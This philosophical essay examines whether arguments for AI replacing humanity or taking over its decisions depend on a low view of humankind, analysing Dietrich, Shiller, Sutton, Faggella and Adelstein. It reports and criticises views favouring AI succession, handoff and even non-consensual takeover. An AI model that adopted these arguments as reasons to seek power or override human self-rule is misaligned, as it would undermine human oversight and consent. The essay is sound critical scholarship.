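# Misanthropic Premises in Arguments for Handing Control to AI

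## What does misanthropy mean in philosophy, and how can it hide inside an argument?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that machines should one day replace human beings. Others argue that machines should make the most important decisions while people go on living under them. Their reasons vary, but many reflect a low opinion of what people have done with the world so far, including wars, slavery, factory farms, and a warming climate that governments understand but mostly leave alone. It is often hard to tell whether an argument depends on that low opinion or only takes its tone from it. Telling the difference requires a fairly exact account of what the opinion is.

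Dictionaries define misanthropy as hatred of humankind, and Alceste, the title character of Molière's play *The Misanthrope* (1666), says that he hates all men. Recent philosophers who use the word mostly drop the hatred. In *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, Ian James Kidd (2021) defines misanthropy as a systematic condemnation of "the moral character of humankind as it has come to be". On this account, misanthropy is a judgement that a person can make with anger, sorrow or no particular emotion. Kidd builds on David E. Cooper, whose book *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018) argues that an honest look at how people treat animals is enough to justify that judgement.

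The misanthrope's verdict is on humankind collectively, so a misanthrope can still admire and love particular people. Jonathan Swift said he detested "that animal called man" but heartily loved John, Peter and Thomas. A list of human vices is not enough to justify the verdict, because a critic can accept every item and still blame a few monsters or a few terrible situations, such as civil war. To block that reply, Kidd says, the misanthrope has to show that human failings are ubiquitous (found nearly everywhere) and entrenched (so deeply part of ordinary institutions and ways of life that a little moral effort won't change them).

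In *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy*, Toby Svoboda (2022) tries to lead readers to a harsh moral judgment of humanity through a thought experiment. A probe finds a planet where one intelligent species is driving the others extinct and endangering itself. The species knows this and has a workable remedy, but mostly declines to act because some of its members would lose a short-term advantage. Svoboda expects readers to judge that species harshly, and then points out its resemblance to us. If rodents overran and wrecked a planet, he adds, we would call it a misfortune and blame nobody, since rodents cannot understand what they are doing. The condemnation depends on the species having been able to act otherwise.

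Kathryn Norlock (2021), in *Misanthropy and Misanthropes*, counts Lisa Gerber among the philosophers who would keep the older definition of misanthropy, which includes hatred. Norlock accepts the wider definition but worries that it covers almost any adult who watches the news and complains that people are awful. She would reserve the noun "misanthrope" for someone who treats that judgment as weighty and lets it govern the rest of their outlook. On her distinction, an argument about AI can contain a misanthropic premise even if its author is cheerful and likes people.

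Two attitudes are easy to mistake for misanthropy. One is philosophical pessimism, the view that something deep in the world or in human existence (suffering, death, meaninglessness) rules out happiness. Kidd points out in *Philosophical Misanthropy* that human life could be cosmically meaningless and people still be morally admirable. The other is low trust, which survey researchers have measured as "misanthropy" by asking whether most people would be fair or helpful. But this kind of trust is a prediction about how strangers will behave. Someone might trust a stranger with their wallet and still condemn humankind for the slaughterhouses that the stranger pays for.

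### Conduct, fixity and worth

Even when it doesn't imply hatred, "misanthropy" covers too much to be useful for analyzing an argument. It helps to separate three claims: humans, taken together, behave very badly; they cannot become much better than they are; and their survival or self-rule has little value, or less value than some alternative. Accepting the first doesn't commit a reader to the others, and people have held each claim while rejecting or ignoring the rest. But the three often appear together, so a reader who accepts the first may feel that the others follow.

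Kidd uses Confucius as an example of someone who condemns human conduct without treating it as fixed. Confucius saw a culture sunk in greed, duplicity and neglect of its own traditions. He spent most of his career trying to repair it by teaching, reviving the old rites and advising any ruler who would listen, though he grew more resigned late in life. Kidd explains in *Why Misanthropy?* (Morgan and Kidd, 2023) that Rousseau blamed society, arguing that private property and social rank feed envy, greed and aggression, whatever people's underlying nature may be. Better institutions might in principle replace the ones that corrupt people, and the phrase "as it has come to be" in Kidd's definition leaves this possibility open.

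In his later book *Pessimism, Quietism, and Nature as Refuge*, which Public Seminar (2024) reviewed, Cooper argues that a society marked by selfishness and greed "does not have the moral resources to reform itself", and that political movements which hope otherwise are deluded. He openly accepts the claim of fixity, but he does not conclude that humanity should end. He recommends a quiet life close to nature, in which a person works on their own character. According to Daily Philosophy's *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, he rejects both engineered extinction and a general refusal to have children as nihilistic and unrealistic.

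That essay is Kidd's review of Todd May's *Should We Go Extinct?*, a book in which the conduct verdict and the worth verdict are in tension on nearly every page. May describes the factory farming of chickens and pigs in detail and sees no clear sign of improvement. He also thinks that the world would lose something real if nobody remained to experience beauty, find out truths or try to live well. He concludes that if people cannot find a more decent way to live, the world might be better off without them. Raja Halwani (2024), in *Virtuous Misanthropes*, separates the two verdicts further. A teacher whose student keeps failing can respond by helping, and a misanthrope who judges humanity a failure can for the same reason think that it needs and deserves help.

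The remaining combinations are less familiar. Someone who thinks people are already decent, and about as decent as they will ever get, accepts the claim about fixity but not the one about conduct. Someone who admires humanity may still believe that a happier and wiser kind of being would be worth more, which is a judgment about worth that involves no moral criticism.

The claim that human failings are fixed also has a weakness. If Svoboda is right that blame requires the ability to do otherwise, then the more firmly a writer insists that people *cannot* behave better, the weaker the grounds for condemning them. A writer can avoid this problem by saying that people could behave better but most won't. An argument about who should hold power can rest on this milder prediction, but the prediction needs evidence about the future, and a list of past crimes supplies only part of it.

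### A misanthropic argument in the open

David Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, states his low verdict where everyone can see it. Anti-natalism is the view that having children is usually or always wrong. Benatar is best known for a different argument for it, which condemns nobody. In that argument coming into existence harms the person who comes into existence, because the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses it. A race of saints would have the same reason to stop having children. The misanthropic argument turns instead on what the new person will do to others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* sets out its steps, which come to this:

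1. We have a presumptive duty not to create new members of any species that causes, and will probably go on causing, enormous pain, suffering and death.
2. Humans cause enormous pain, suffering and death.
3. So we have a presumptive duty not to create new humans.

Benatar spends most of his effort on step 2. He cites the mass killings of history, with many hundreds of millions of dead, and everyday lying, cheating and ingratitude. He then turns to animals. By his figures, people slaughter more than 63 billion land animals a year for food and kill about 103.6 billion aquatic animals for food and other uses, and the average meat eater eats at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime. He also cites pollution and climate change.

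The duty in Step 1 is only to refrain from breeding members of a dangerous species oneself, not to kill existing members or stop others from breeding. Benatar supports it with a comparison: if somebody bred an animal as destructive as human beings, nearly everyone would condemn the breeder. The duty is "presumptive", meaning that good enough reasons can defeat it, and the most obvious such reason is the good that people do. Benatar thinks the duty is "very rarely if ever defeated". In his view, saving two lives would not make up for one violent murder, and the good that new people might do for later generations doesn't count, since those generations would not exist if everyone did their duty. A critic could reply that, by the same reasoning, harms to people who would never exist might not count either, although harms to animals still would.

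There is also a small gap between the steps. Step 1 concerns species that cause great harm *and will probably continue to cause it*, while step 2 is only that humans cause it. To connect them, Benatar must also claim that humans will not change much, which is a modest version of the claim of fixity. Few readers will dispute this over a single generation, the period that matters to someone deciding whether to have a child, but the assumption is easy to miss. The argument does not depend on a judgment about human worth. It requires the harm to outweigh the good, which is compatible with placing a very high value on human life.

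### Premises that stay out of sight

A hidden premise is a claim that an argument needs to reach its conclusion but does not state. Most are harmless. "It's raining, so take an umbrella" leaves out that you would rather stay dry. A hidden premise becomes a problem when people would dispute it if they saw it written down. The deletion test is one way to find out what an argument depends on. You write out every step, remove one, and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the argument never depended on that step, however much space the author gave it.

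No statement about what people have done can establish, by itself, who should rule. One reason, which goes back to David Hume, is that a premise that only reports what is the case contains no "should", so a "should" in the conclusion has to come from somewhere else. Another is that people's record, however bad, contains no information about how a replacement for them would do. This second problem remains even if the argument tries to avoid the first by starting from a moral verdict, such as "people have behaved wickedly".

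Kidd sorts misanthropes into four main stances, taking the first two names from Kant. The Enemy of Mankind wants to harm people, or at least looks forward to harm coming to them. The Fugitive flees from them, to a monastery or an island. The Activist, like Confucius, tries to reform the world. The Quietist, like the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi, stays in the world but keeps his desires simple and avoids positions of power. All four share the verdict on humankind but adopt incompatible plans for living, and none of them plans to find humanity a new government. Their other beliefs must therefore explain why they choose one plan over another.

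Someone talking about the future might say, "People have always waged war, so AI should take the big decisions." The full argument might run as follows.

1. People have always waged war.
2. People will not improve enough to be safe with the big decisions.
3. AI would take those decisions better than people in the same position.
4. Whoever would take decisions better has a right to take them.
5. So AI should take the big decisions.

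The speaker gave steps 1 and 5. Step 2 repeats the claim of fixity. Step 3 is a comparative claim, and step 4 is a principle about authority that does not concern war or machines.

Without step 4, the argument establishes only a fact about skill, and being a better driver does not give someone the right to take the wheel of a stranger's car. Without step 3, the argument still includes the claim that human rulers are dangerous, but it gives no reason to expect a machine to be better. Comparing humans with something other than a machine cannot supply that reason. Cooper (2021), in *Humankind, Animals and Misanthropy*, argues that humankind comes off badly in a moral comparison with animals, and he may be right, but that does not show that a machine would rule better than humans.

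The argument can do without steps 1 and 2, including the only premise the speaker stated, if step 3 means that AI would decide better than people *will* decide when it matters. Steps 3 and 4 are then enough to support the conclusion. The history of war becomes evidence for step 3, and other evidence could replace it. For example, someone who believed that humans were peaceable and steadily improving could still accept steps 3 and 4, and therefore the conclusion, because machines will calculate faster and forget less.

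But that depends on how one fills the gap. Suppose that, in place of step 4, the speaker meant that a species that keeps killing on such a scale *forfeits* its claim to govern itself once something better is available. The conclusion would then depend on the record of war, because without it there would be no forfeit. The two versions sound alike in conversation but face different objections. Good news about human conduct would defeat the forfeiture version but not the other, provided that the machines still did better.

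The test applies to an argument as someone has written it out, and a hostile reader can always add a premise the author never needed. A fair reconstruction stays close to what the author said and uses the mildest premises that are enough to support the conclusion. The test also doesn't show whether a premise is true or what the author feels, since a writer may despise humanity and still argue for AI rule without relying on that contempt.

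### What "taking the decisions" could mean

The example's conclusion is also vague. It could describe at least three futures, and the arguments for them need different premises.

Succession is the replacement of humanity by AI as the main form of intelligent life. It need not be violent, and some who favour it imagine a gradual and even affectionate farewell. An argument for succession has to make the loss of humanity acceptable, which requires some judgment of worth, even if only the mild one that the successors would be worth more. (Kidd, in Daily Philosophy's *Transhumanism and Misanthropy*, suspects that a judgment of human conduct lies behind much of the related hope for "posthumans".) A handoff is a deliberate transfer of high-stakes decisions from humans to AI, with humans still living. People can favour a handoff without thinking that human life has little worth, but step 4 does assume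 that their claim to run their own affairs gives way to better results. A takeover is the seizure of decisive power by an AI, or by people using AI, without general consent. Defending one requires the further premise that consent can be dispensed with. A takeover might also leave a small group of people in charge, in which case an argument based on the wickedness of human rulers would have helped put new human rulers in power.

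All three cases propose giving power to AI, which is odd because the leading AI systems learn a great deal from the people they are supposed to outdo. Most of these systems are built around a language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, which developers train in two stages. In pretraining, the model processes a vast amount of text, much of it from books and the web, and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make that token slightly more probable. After many such adjustments, the model can continue many kinds of text in the appropriate style, including sermons, physics papers and rants against humanity. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant. They train it on examples of good answers, then have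 it produce its own answers, which people, other models or automatic checks score, and adjust it towards those that scored well. Developers also use this stage to reduce misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against what they and the users legitimately intend, such as deception or power-seeking. A model could pick up a low opinion of humanity from the pretraining text, and post-training could then weaken it, strengthen it or leave it unchanged.

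## Do arguments for replacing humans with AI depend on a low view of humanity?

The idea that AI should replace humanity has a small but well-placed following. In September 2025, Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be okay if humans did not survive at all. He argued that AIs had learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

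Nobody seems to have counted how many people think like this. A 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length, calls it a niche position with influential believers. In the essay, Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, says the believers are few but hold "stations of great influence". Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, may be one of them. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* retells a story from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* in which Page argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life is the desirable next step in cosmic evolution. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi posted, Jasmine Sun recalled a conference guest who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be running the show in the future. Sun doubts that such views are common inside the AI companies.

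Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to a bigger program. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us, though Musk's sentence leaves open what happens to the bootloader afterwards.

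"Monkeys" and "bootloader" are unflattering words, but an argument that uses such words may work just as well without them. Two philosophers have written out the case for succession in enough detail to check whether it depends on a low view of humanity.

### Dietrich's argument from human badness

Eric Dietrich argues in *After the Humans are Gone* that the best thing that could happen to humans and the rest of life on Earth would be for humans to build intelligent machines and then cause their own extinction. His argument, drawn from that paper and its companion, *Homo sapiens 2.0*, is roughly as follows.

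1. Humans are causing a mass extinction of other species. (conduct)
2. Ordinary humans commonly lie, cheat, steal, assault, rape, abuse children and discriminate. (conduct)
3. Evolution gave us the tendencies behind this behaviour. (support for fixity)
4. So education and social reform will not make us good enough. (fixity)
5. What deserves to survive is our intelligence, our art and science, and the better part of our morality, and machines could have all of these without the bad tendencies. Humans as such do not deserve preserving. (worth, plus a comparative claim)
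6. If we can build such machines, we have a duty to build them and then leave.
7. So we should build them and go.

For step 1, he cites biologists who think that up to 20 percent of living species could vanish within 30 years, and E. O. Wilson's 2002 estimate that half could be gone in a century at current rates of destruction. He concludes, "So, humans are asteroids." In step 2, he deliberately leaves out Hitler and Pol Pot because his subject is how ordinary people behave, and he points out that almost everybody has lied, cheated or stolen at some time.

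Step 3 rests on three preferences that Dietrich thinks evolution gave us: for kin, for our own group and for mating. He connects them with violence by stepfathers, racism and rape. Researchers dispute some of these explanations. Even if all of them are right, step 4 needs further support, because an evolved tendency can produce much more bad behaviour in one society than in another. Dietrich gives examples himself. He writes that "we get better at being moral", and that nations that openly embraced slavery came to see it as wrong, while societies that only exploited their environment now partly defend it.

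So his claim of fixity is that people are "morally bounded" and cannot rise to the level that the flourishing of all life requires. This is the weakest part of the argument, because it needs some evidence that moral progress is slowing or must stop, and he offers little beyond the remark that education and good upbringing fairly obviously don't work. In the other paper he expects teaching to fail or to "require draconian social measures", but he invites anyone who disagrees to try it.

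Dietrich says at the end of his first section, before he mentions any machines, that the damage we do and the entrenchment of our behaviour support a moral argument for extinguishing ourselves soon. He grants that art and science, which would disappear with us, used to justify our existence, but says they stopped doing so when human-level AI became a real possibility. In effect, he values humanity for its art and science, and sees no justification for our existence once something else can carry them on.

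The machines therefore have to be very good. He proposes to discover the algorithms of the human mind and remove at least some of the parts responsible for abominable behaviour. He expects any machine with human-level intelligence to be conscious. Sympathy would follow from what he calls the Copernican turn, the recognition that one is not the centre of the universe and that others matter as much as oneself. Machines that made this turn would see immediately that slavery is wrong, which took humans thousands of years. Nobody has built AI by editing the algorithms of the human mind. Today's language models learn from human writing, including writing by people who never made the Copernican turn.

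He also considers a less familiar objection. To stop the machines from favouring their own kind, he would give them a strictly scientific outlook from the start. Never having believed that the sun was a god, they might feel no awe, and so produce no art or profound science. He calls this Weinberg's Problem, after the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more it also seems pointless. His answer to the problem is that philosophy would lead the machines to wonder, because consciousness, free will and the nature of morality would baffle them as they baffle us.

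The answer has a drawback, though. He says the machines won't know whether an act is right because of its results or in itself. People don't know either, and this is one of the disagreements that could decide whether a species should end itself for better results.

The argument depends on each part of its low verdict on humanity. Dietrich says that once the machines exist, our staying would be "at best pointless and at worst detrimental". If steps 1 and 2 were false and humans did little harm, only "pointless" would remain, and being pointless would not oblige people to disappear. If step 4 were false, teaching people would be an alternative to replacing them. And if human lives mattered in their own right, as well as for the art and science they produce, the machines could not make up the whole loss.

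The argument doesn't require blaming humans. People who want to deflect an asteroid don't have to condemn it; they need to know only that it is dangerous and won't turn by itself. A reader could likewise soften steps 1 and 2 into claims about harm, as with Svoboda's rodents, and still have a reason for humans to stop. But Dietrich judges our worth directly from our moral limits. That inference is odd, because dogs have moral limits too, and few people conclude that dogs are not worth preserving.

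By his account, the machines would be our moral superiors and therefore would not kill us. If so, they might live beside us and help prevent the worst of the damage, an option he overlooks. That would be an argument for AI influence over living humans without requiring human extinction.

### Shiller's argument from better lives

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in *Bioethics*, reaches nearly the same conclusion but hardly relies on human wickedness. Shiller takes for granted that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for happiness. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out "the vicious traits that presently afflict humanity".

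Shiller then needs a principle about future generations that accounts for the fact that large decisions change who will be born. If we burn less coal, different people will meet and have children at different times, and after a century or two everyone alive may be someone who would not otherwise have existed. People who live on a hotter planet because we burned the coal can't complain that we made *them* worse off, since otherwise they would not exist. Most of us still think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller's Future Nonmaleficence Principle therefore forbids improving our own well-being when doing so causes far greater harm to future generations, even if our choice affects who those generations are.

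Under his Future Beneficence Principle, which extends the same idea from harming to helping, we should make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make the lives of future people much better, even if this changes who those people will be. Many people feel that harming is worse than failing to help, and would accept the first principle but reject this one. Shiller replies that the difference is hard to maintain when each option brings different people into existence, because there is then no particular person whose life we make worse. A rule against lowering well-being can then only mean that we shouldn't choose the future with less of it, which is much the same as saying we should choose the future with more. He adds that most big policies will do both good and harm in the far future, so we could hardly do anything if only the harm counted.

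Put together, his argument is this.

1. We will be able to make artificial minds with every morally relevant capacity of natural ones.
2. We will be able to leave out our vices fairly easily.
3. So we will be able to make creatures whose lives are much better than human lives, and who use resources more efficiently.
4. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when it costs us comparatively little.
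5. Replacing ourselves could cost us comparatively little.
6. So once we can make such creatures, we should replace ourselves with them.

The last step comes with unusual limits. Shiller says that his proposal does not justify forcing replacement on existing people and does not involve anybody's suicide. Humanity would end through generational replacement, or by petering out as each generation was much smaller than the last. People might keep a right to have natural children. He doesn't claim that we have a strict obligation to replace ourselves, only that it would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He would even allow small communities of humans to remain for the sake of diversity. (If nobody may use force, and some people go on wanting children, humans may well remain in larger numbers than that.)

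In his main argument, Shiller mentions vice only in step 2, as one item in a longer list of what is wrong with human lives. He begins with ageing, painful joints and failing minds, moves on to desires that we can't satisfy, and only then says that people are aggressive, callous and cruel. Each of these counts because it makes lives worse. He brings up environmental damage again in his replies to objections, to support a point about efficiency.

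An invented example shows how little the argument for replacement depends on human character. Suppose a certain amount of land and energy can support either one human life with a well-being of 60 or three artificial lives at 90 each. The totals are 60 and 270. If moral education eliminated cruelty and raised the human life to 80, the artificial lives would still have more well-being, both in total and on average. If medicine then raised the human life to 90, the averages would be equal, but the totals would be 90 and 270. Shiller makes this last point himself when he considers the objection that we could perfect human beings, since even perfect humans would need food and space.

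The argument therefore hardly depends on how well or badly people behave, and it would apply equally to a world of kind, peaceful people. It requires the judgment that whatever is valuable in human lives is also available in other lives, and that we should prefer the lives with more of it. This judgment condemns nobody. It resembles Julian Savulescu's principle, on which Shiller draws, that a parent should choose, among possible children, the one likely to have the best life.

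People who resist the conclusion have better objections available. They can dispute step 1, since the totals in the example would be 60 and 0 if the machines felt nothing. In the Astral Codex Ten essay *Should The Future Be Human?*, the writer would want a successor to be conscious and to consist of distinct individuals, and notes that existing AIs have nothing like the brain waves closely linked with consciousness in humans. People can also reject the idea that we should choose a future as if we had no stake in who lives in it. In the post *why i am not a successionist*, the writer prefers a future in which our actual descendants spread over the planets, even if it contains fewer "utils" (units of well-being).

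Shiller groups such attachments with biases in favour of one's own race or sex. That seems too quick, since few people think that parents wrong other children by caring most about their own. He says readers who reject his conclusion may treat the paper as a reductio, an argument whose unacceptable implications show that at least one of its assumptions is wrong. They then have to say which assumption they give up.

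### Children, destiny and greater minds

Other successionists are less systematic and often give their reasons in a sentence or two. The roboticist Hans Moravec, author of *Mind Children* (1988), is a leading example of the appeal to kinship. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes him saying that future machines don't alarm him as they do many others, because he regards them as our offspring, built in our image, "ourselves in more potent form". This reasoning assumes that something in us is worth passing on, which rules out a low opinion of humanity. If people were as bad as Dietrich thinks, a more potent version of us would be a reason for alarm.

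Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, also compares AIs to children. In extracts from a Wall Street Journal essay published on Slashdot, he asks whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The essay's writer asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. If humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK".

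The analogy with children doesn't support wiping people out. Parents who accept that a child will grow up and make its own choices have not agreed to let the child kill them, and the law restrains grown children too. To get from the button to wiping us out, Sutton needs the separate premise that a better universe matters more than our survival in it. That premise is a judgment of worth, and it doesn't require that people behave badly, since we might hold the universe back just by being slow. It also permits more than Shiller does, who rules out force.

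Faggella's argument rests mainly on the value of greater minds. Vox reports that, at his symposium, he called consciousness a flame that may be the most precious thing in the universe. In his view, humanity carries the flame for now but may not be its best carrier, and AI might take it much further and produce forms of value that we can't imagine. David Shapiro, who once believed something similar, sums up Faggella's view in *"AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor."* (2026) as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

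Faggella can be rude about humans, as in a post Kulveit quotes about how bad an ending "dumb apes forever" would be for life on Earth. But being dumb is not a moral failing, and his objection would apply equally to morally perfect humans who never produced anything greater. His argument depends on a ranking of minds and the claim that biological humans can't rank high enough. He has described the successor he wants as standing above humans as humans stand above rodents. Such a ranking fits badly with Dietrich's case, which counts our treatment of lesser animals as one of the worst things about us. If a higher rank entitles its holder to the future, the ranking more or less allows what humans have done to other species.

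Finally, some arguments appeal to inevitability. Kulveit quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who write that the only real choice is whether to hasten a technological revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it. They are not writing about extinction, but people make the same argument about succession. Effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI development to go as fast as possible, makes a more cosmic version of the argument. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, says the movement has faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems, and Vox quotes him saying that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

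This argument doesn't require a low view of human conduct, but it has the gap Hume pointed out between what is and what ought to be. Even if the universe does tend towards something, it doesn't follow that we should help it along. Most people try to put off death, for example, even though it's inevitable.

The table gives the result of removing each kind of verdict from these arguments.

| Argument | Verdict on conduct | Claim of fixity | Verdict on worth | What else it needs |
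|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietrich | Needed, at least as a claim about harm | Needed | Needed: humans matter mainly for things that machines could carry on | Machines that keep our good traits and lose the bad ones |
| Shiller | Not needed | Not needed if machines use resources more efficiently | Needed: better lives can replace human lives without serious loss | A duty to benefit future generations at low cost |
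| Moravec | Not needed, and would weaken the argument | Not needed | A mild form: our "children" can take our place | Real kinship between people and machines |
| Sutton | Not needed | Not needed for the point about control | Needed only for his answer about extinction | The analogy with raising a child |
| Faggella | Not needed | Needed as a claim about ability, not morals | Needed: greater minds matter more | A duty to make way for them |
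| Inevitability | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | A reason to help along what will happen anyway |

Only one of the six rows describes an argument that relies on a moral judgment of humankind. The sample is small, and I have no reason to think it matches how often people use each argument, but the pattern matters for answering them. Evidence that people are kinder or more peaceful than we thought could seriously weaken Dietrich's case, but it would barely affect Shiller's or Faggella's, because their low estimate concerns how well humans live or how much they can do. The Wall Street Journal writer noticed a similar distaste for the human body as a slow and fragile vessel. That is a low view of humanity, but it isn't misanthropy in the sense of a moral judgment.

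### Is transhumanism misanthropic underneath?

Kidd would say this excuses too many people. In his Daily Philosophy essay, he argues that much of transhumanism is misanthropic at its core, even though its supporters prefer upbeat talk of upgrades and liberation. Transhumanists want to use technology to end ageing and disease and expand our mental powers, perhaps until the result is no longer human.

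Kidd argues that transhumanists and misanthropes both think humanity's moral performance is dreadful, and that both blame the kind of creature we are. On their view, our bodies have appetites and fears that make us greedy and cowardly, we reason badly about distant consequences, and we inherited tribalism and aggression from our primate ancestors. If these failings come with being human, then no amount of activism, political reform or philosophical teaching will remove them, and we would have to become something else. Kidd finds traces of this view in transhumanist language, such as the aspiration to create persons who are "smarter and more virtuous" than we can be.

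This accurately describes Dietrich, but it less clearly describes people who mainly want to live longer. The case for curing ageing doesn't depend on a moral verdict on humanity, because death and dementia happen to good people too. Kidd acknowledges that transhumanists don't often emphasise the misanthropy he finds. This might mean that they hide the premise, perhaps from themselves, but it might also mean that they don't hold it. His thesis is strongest for those who want to improve human morals by technical means, since they must think that our morals are poor and that ordinary methods won't fix them.

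Transhumanists, he reports, resist the label "antihumanist" and see present humans as the early stages of a higher form of life. Their best reply is probably that they want humanity to continue in a better condition. Torres (2026), a critic of the movement, supports part of this reply in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*. According to Torres, many in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to take over from our species reject AI succession because they want the posthumans to be "extensions of us". On this view, wanting people to become wiser or healthier doesn't condemn them, just as wanting a child to learn to read doesn't condemn the child.

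Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts an interview in which Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, then said yes. He added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. The hesitation understandably alarmed many listeners, but Thiel's complaint was that existing ways of transforming people don't go far enough, not that people are wicked.

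The reply is weaker when applied to people who are not transformed. According to Vox, a biologist at the New York symposium told attendees that only a select group of humans would reach the next evolutionary stage. The continuation of some version of humanity would be little comfort to everyone else.

### Misanthropy as a way of softening the loss

The deletion test shows which premises an argument needs, but not why people find the argument attractive. A premise that the argument doesn't logically need may still do a lot to persuade people. Kulveit offers a possible explanation by treating successionism as a set of memes (ideas that spread from mind to mind and change along the way) and asking why they might spread whether or not they are true.

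His answer starts with the discomfort people feel about AI. Many people who build it know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but also want to think of themselves as good. Others are sad at the prospect of machines making their skills and achievements irrelevant, dread extinction, or don't want to end up on the wrong side of history. He thinks these tensions are strongest among people close to the work. An ideology that presented the replacement of humanity as heroic or destined would relieve all these tensions at once, so it would have a good chance of catching on. Nobody has to design such an ideology, because people recombine old ideas and repeat the combinations that bring relief.

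Risking the loss of humanity feels less dreadful to someone who holds the old misanthropic idea that people are cruel, irrational and "just apes". Kulveit adds that guilt about animals and the environment can turn into a sense that replacement would be fair, almost a deserved punishment. A low view of humanity can make replacement easier to accept even when it isn't a premise of the argument. Shiller's argument doesn't need that premise, but someone might accept the argument and find its conclusion bearable only because they already think poorly of people.

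This account is plausible, and it would explain why words like "apes" and "monkeys" appear alongside arguments that don't need them. But the evidence is thin. Kulveit's quotations show that successionists say such things, but not that the misanthropy came first or that it made anyone more willing to accept replacement. An experiment could test this fairly easily by having some people read about human cruelty and others about human kindness, then asking both groups about an AI successor.

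A commenter objected to the post's approach, arguing that it is bad form to "psychologize one's political opponents" before answering their arguments. The commenter added that someone could write much the same post about people who worry about AI safety, since they also belong to a group and hold beliefs that give them a heroic part to play. The commenter suggested three separate posts, one on how such sets of ideas spread, one against successionism, and one applying the first to the second. Another reader strongly disagreed and called the post a brilliant analysis of how people in the industry can become dangerous.

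Kulveit conceded some of this. He said that he had overlapping concerns about the ideas of people who predict doom, and that he could have used several examples instead of one. He had already said in the post that he believes successionist ideologies are false and dangerous, and that he would concentrate on defences against them. He lists a few counter-arguments in an appendix. One is that successionists tend to defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then behave as if they had shown that the forms we are likely to get would be good.

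That counter-argument matters more than the psychological explanation because it applies whatever anyone's motives are. Shiller's conclusion covers only creatures whose lives are much better than ours, and Faggella asks for a *worthy* successor. Neither argument shows that the systems companies will actually build would meet its condition. The commenter is right that a comforting belief can be true, and explaining why people like an argument doesn't show whether its premises are true. But it does give people a reason to check those premises again, especially if their jobs would be easier to live with if the premises were true.

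## Do arguments for letting AI govern people depend on a low view of humanity?

An argument for handing control to AI needs a reason for people to stop making the most important decisions. It doesn't have to make the loss of humanity acceptable, because a handoff would leave people alive. One reason could be that people are selfish or cruel. But they might also be too slow or know too little, and neither is a moral failing.

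In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues that in the best future AIs would make most high-stakes decisions. He points out that voters already hand power to representatives, and that every generation eventually hands the world to the next. In a footnote he sides with Faggella's "worthy successor" idea, but his proposal is milder than succession, since humans might keep the solar system and a large share of other resources.

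He wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might change as AI becomes very powerful. On Forethought's podcast, he discussed several ways a handoff could happen. People might elect an AI ("President Claude", after Anthropic's model), or AIs might gradually gain power without anyone deciding that they should. Countries might also give the vote to digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers, which could eventually far outnumber humans.

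### Adelstein's case

Adelstein argues for a handoff on grounds of virtue, intelligence and speed. He says humans have each virtue only to a fairly limited degree because evolution, which is blind and morally indifferent, produced them. Developers can build AIs with moral aims in mind, so he sees less of a limit on how compassionate or scrupulous an AI could be. He thinks AIs are already nicer and more reflective than people. He says Claude isn't coherent enough to be president, but suspects that if it were, he would prefer its decisions to those of most presidents. These impressions are weak evidence of virtue, because a chatbot risks nothing by giving a polite and thoughtful answer, while a president has to stay honest when honesty might lose an election.

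Intelligence matters because some future decisions will depend on difficult questions of fact. People may have to divide up the resources of space without wasting most of them in competition, or stop a small group from threatening an enormous civilisation. Speed matters because AI could advance so quickly that some threats would require a response before any human had time to think.

These grounds would support a handoff to any AI that was good, clever and fast. Adelstein also wants the AIs to revise their values when they meet better moral arguments. He compares three futures. In an optimal world, decisions follow the right moral values. In a compromise world, they follow a reasonable bargain among moral theories, and in an unguided world they follow no particular values, much as they do now. He guesses that the compromise world has less than 10 percent of the value of the optimal world,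 and that the unguided world has less than 10 percent of the value of the compromise world, or less than 1 percent of the value of the optimal one. He expects something like the unguided world if humans stay in charge.

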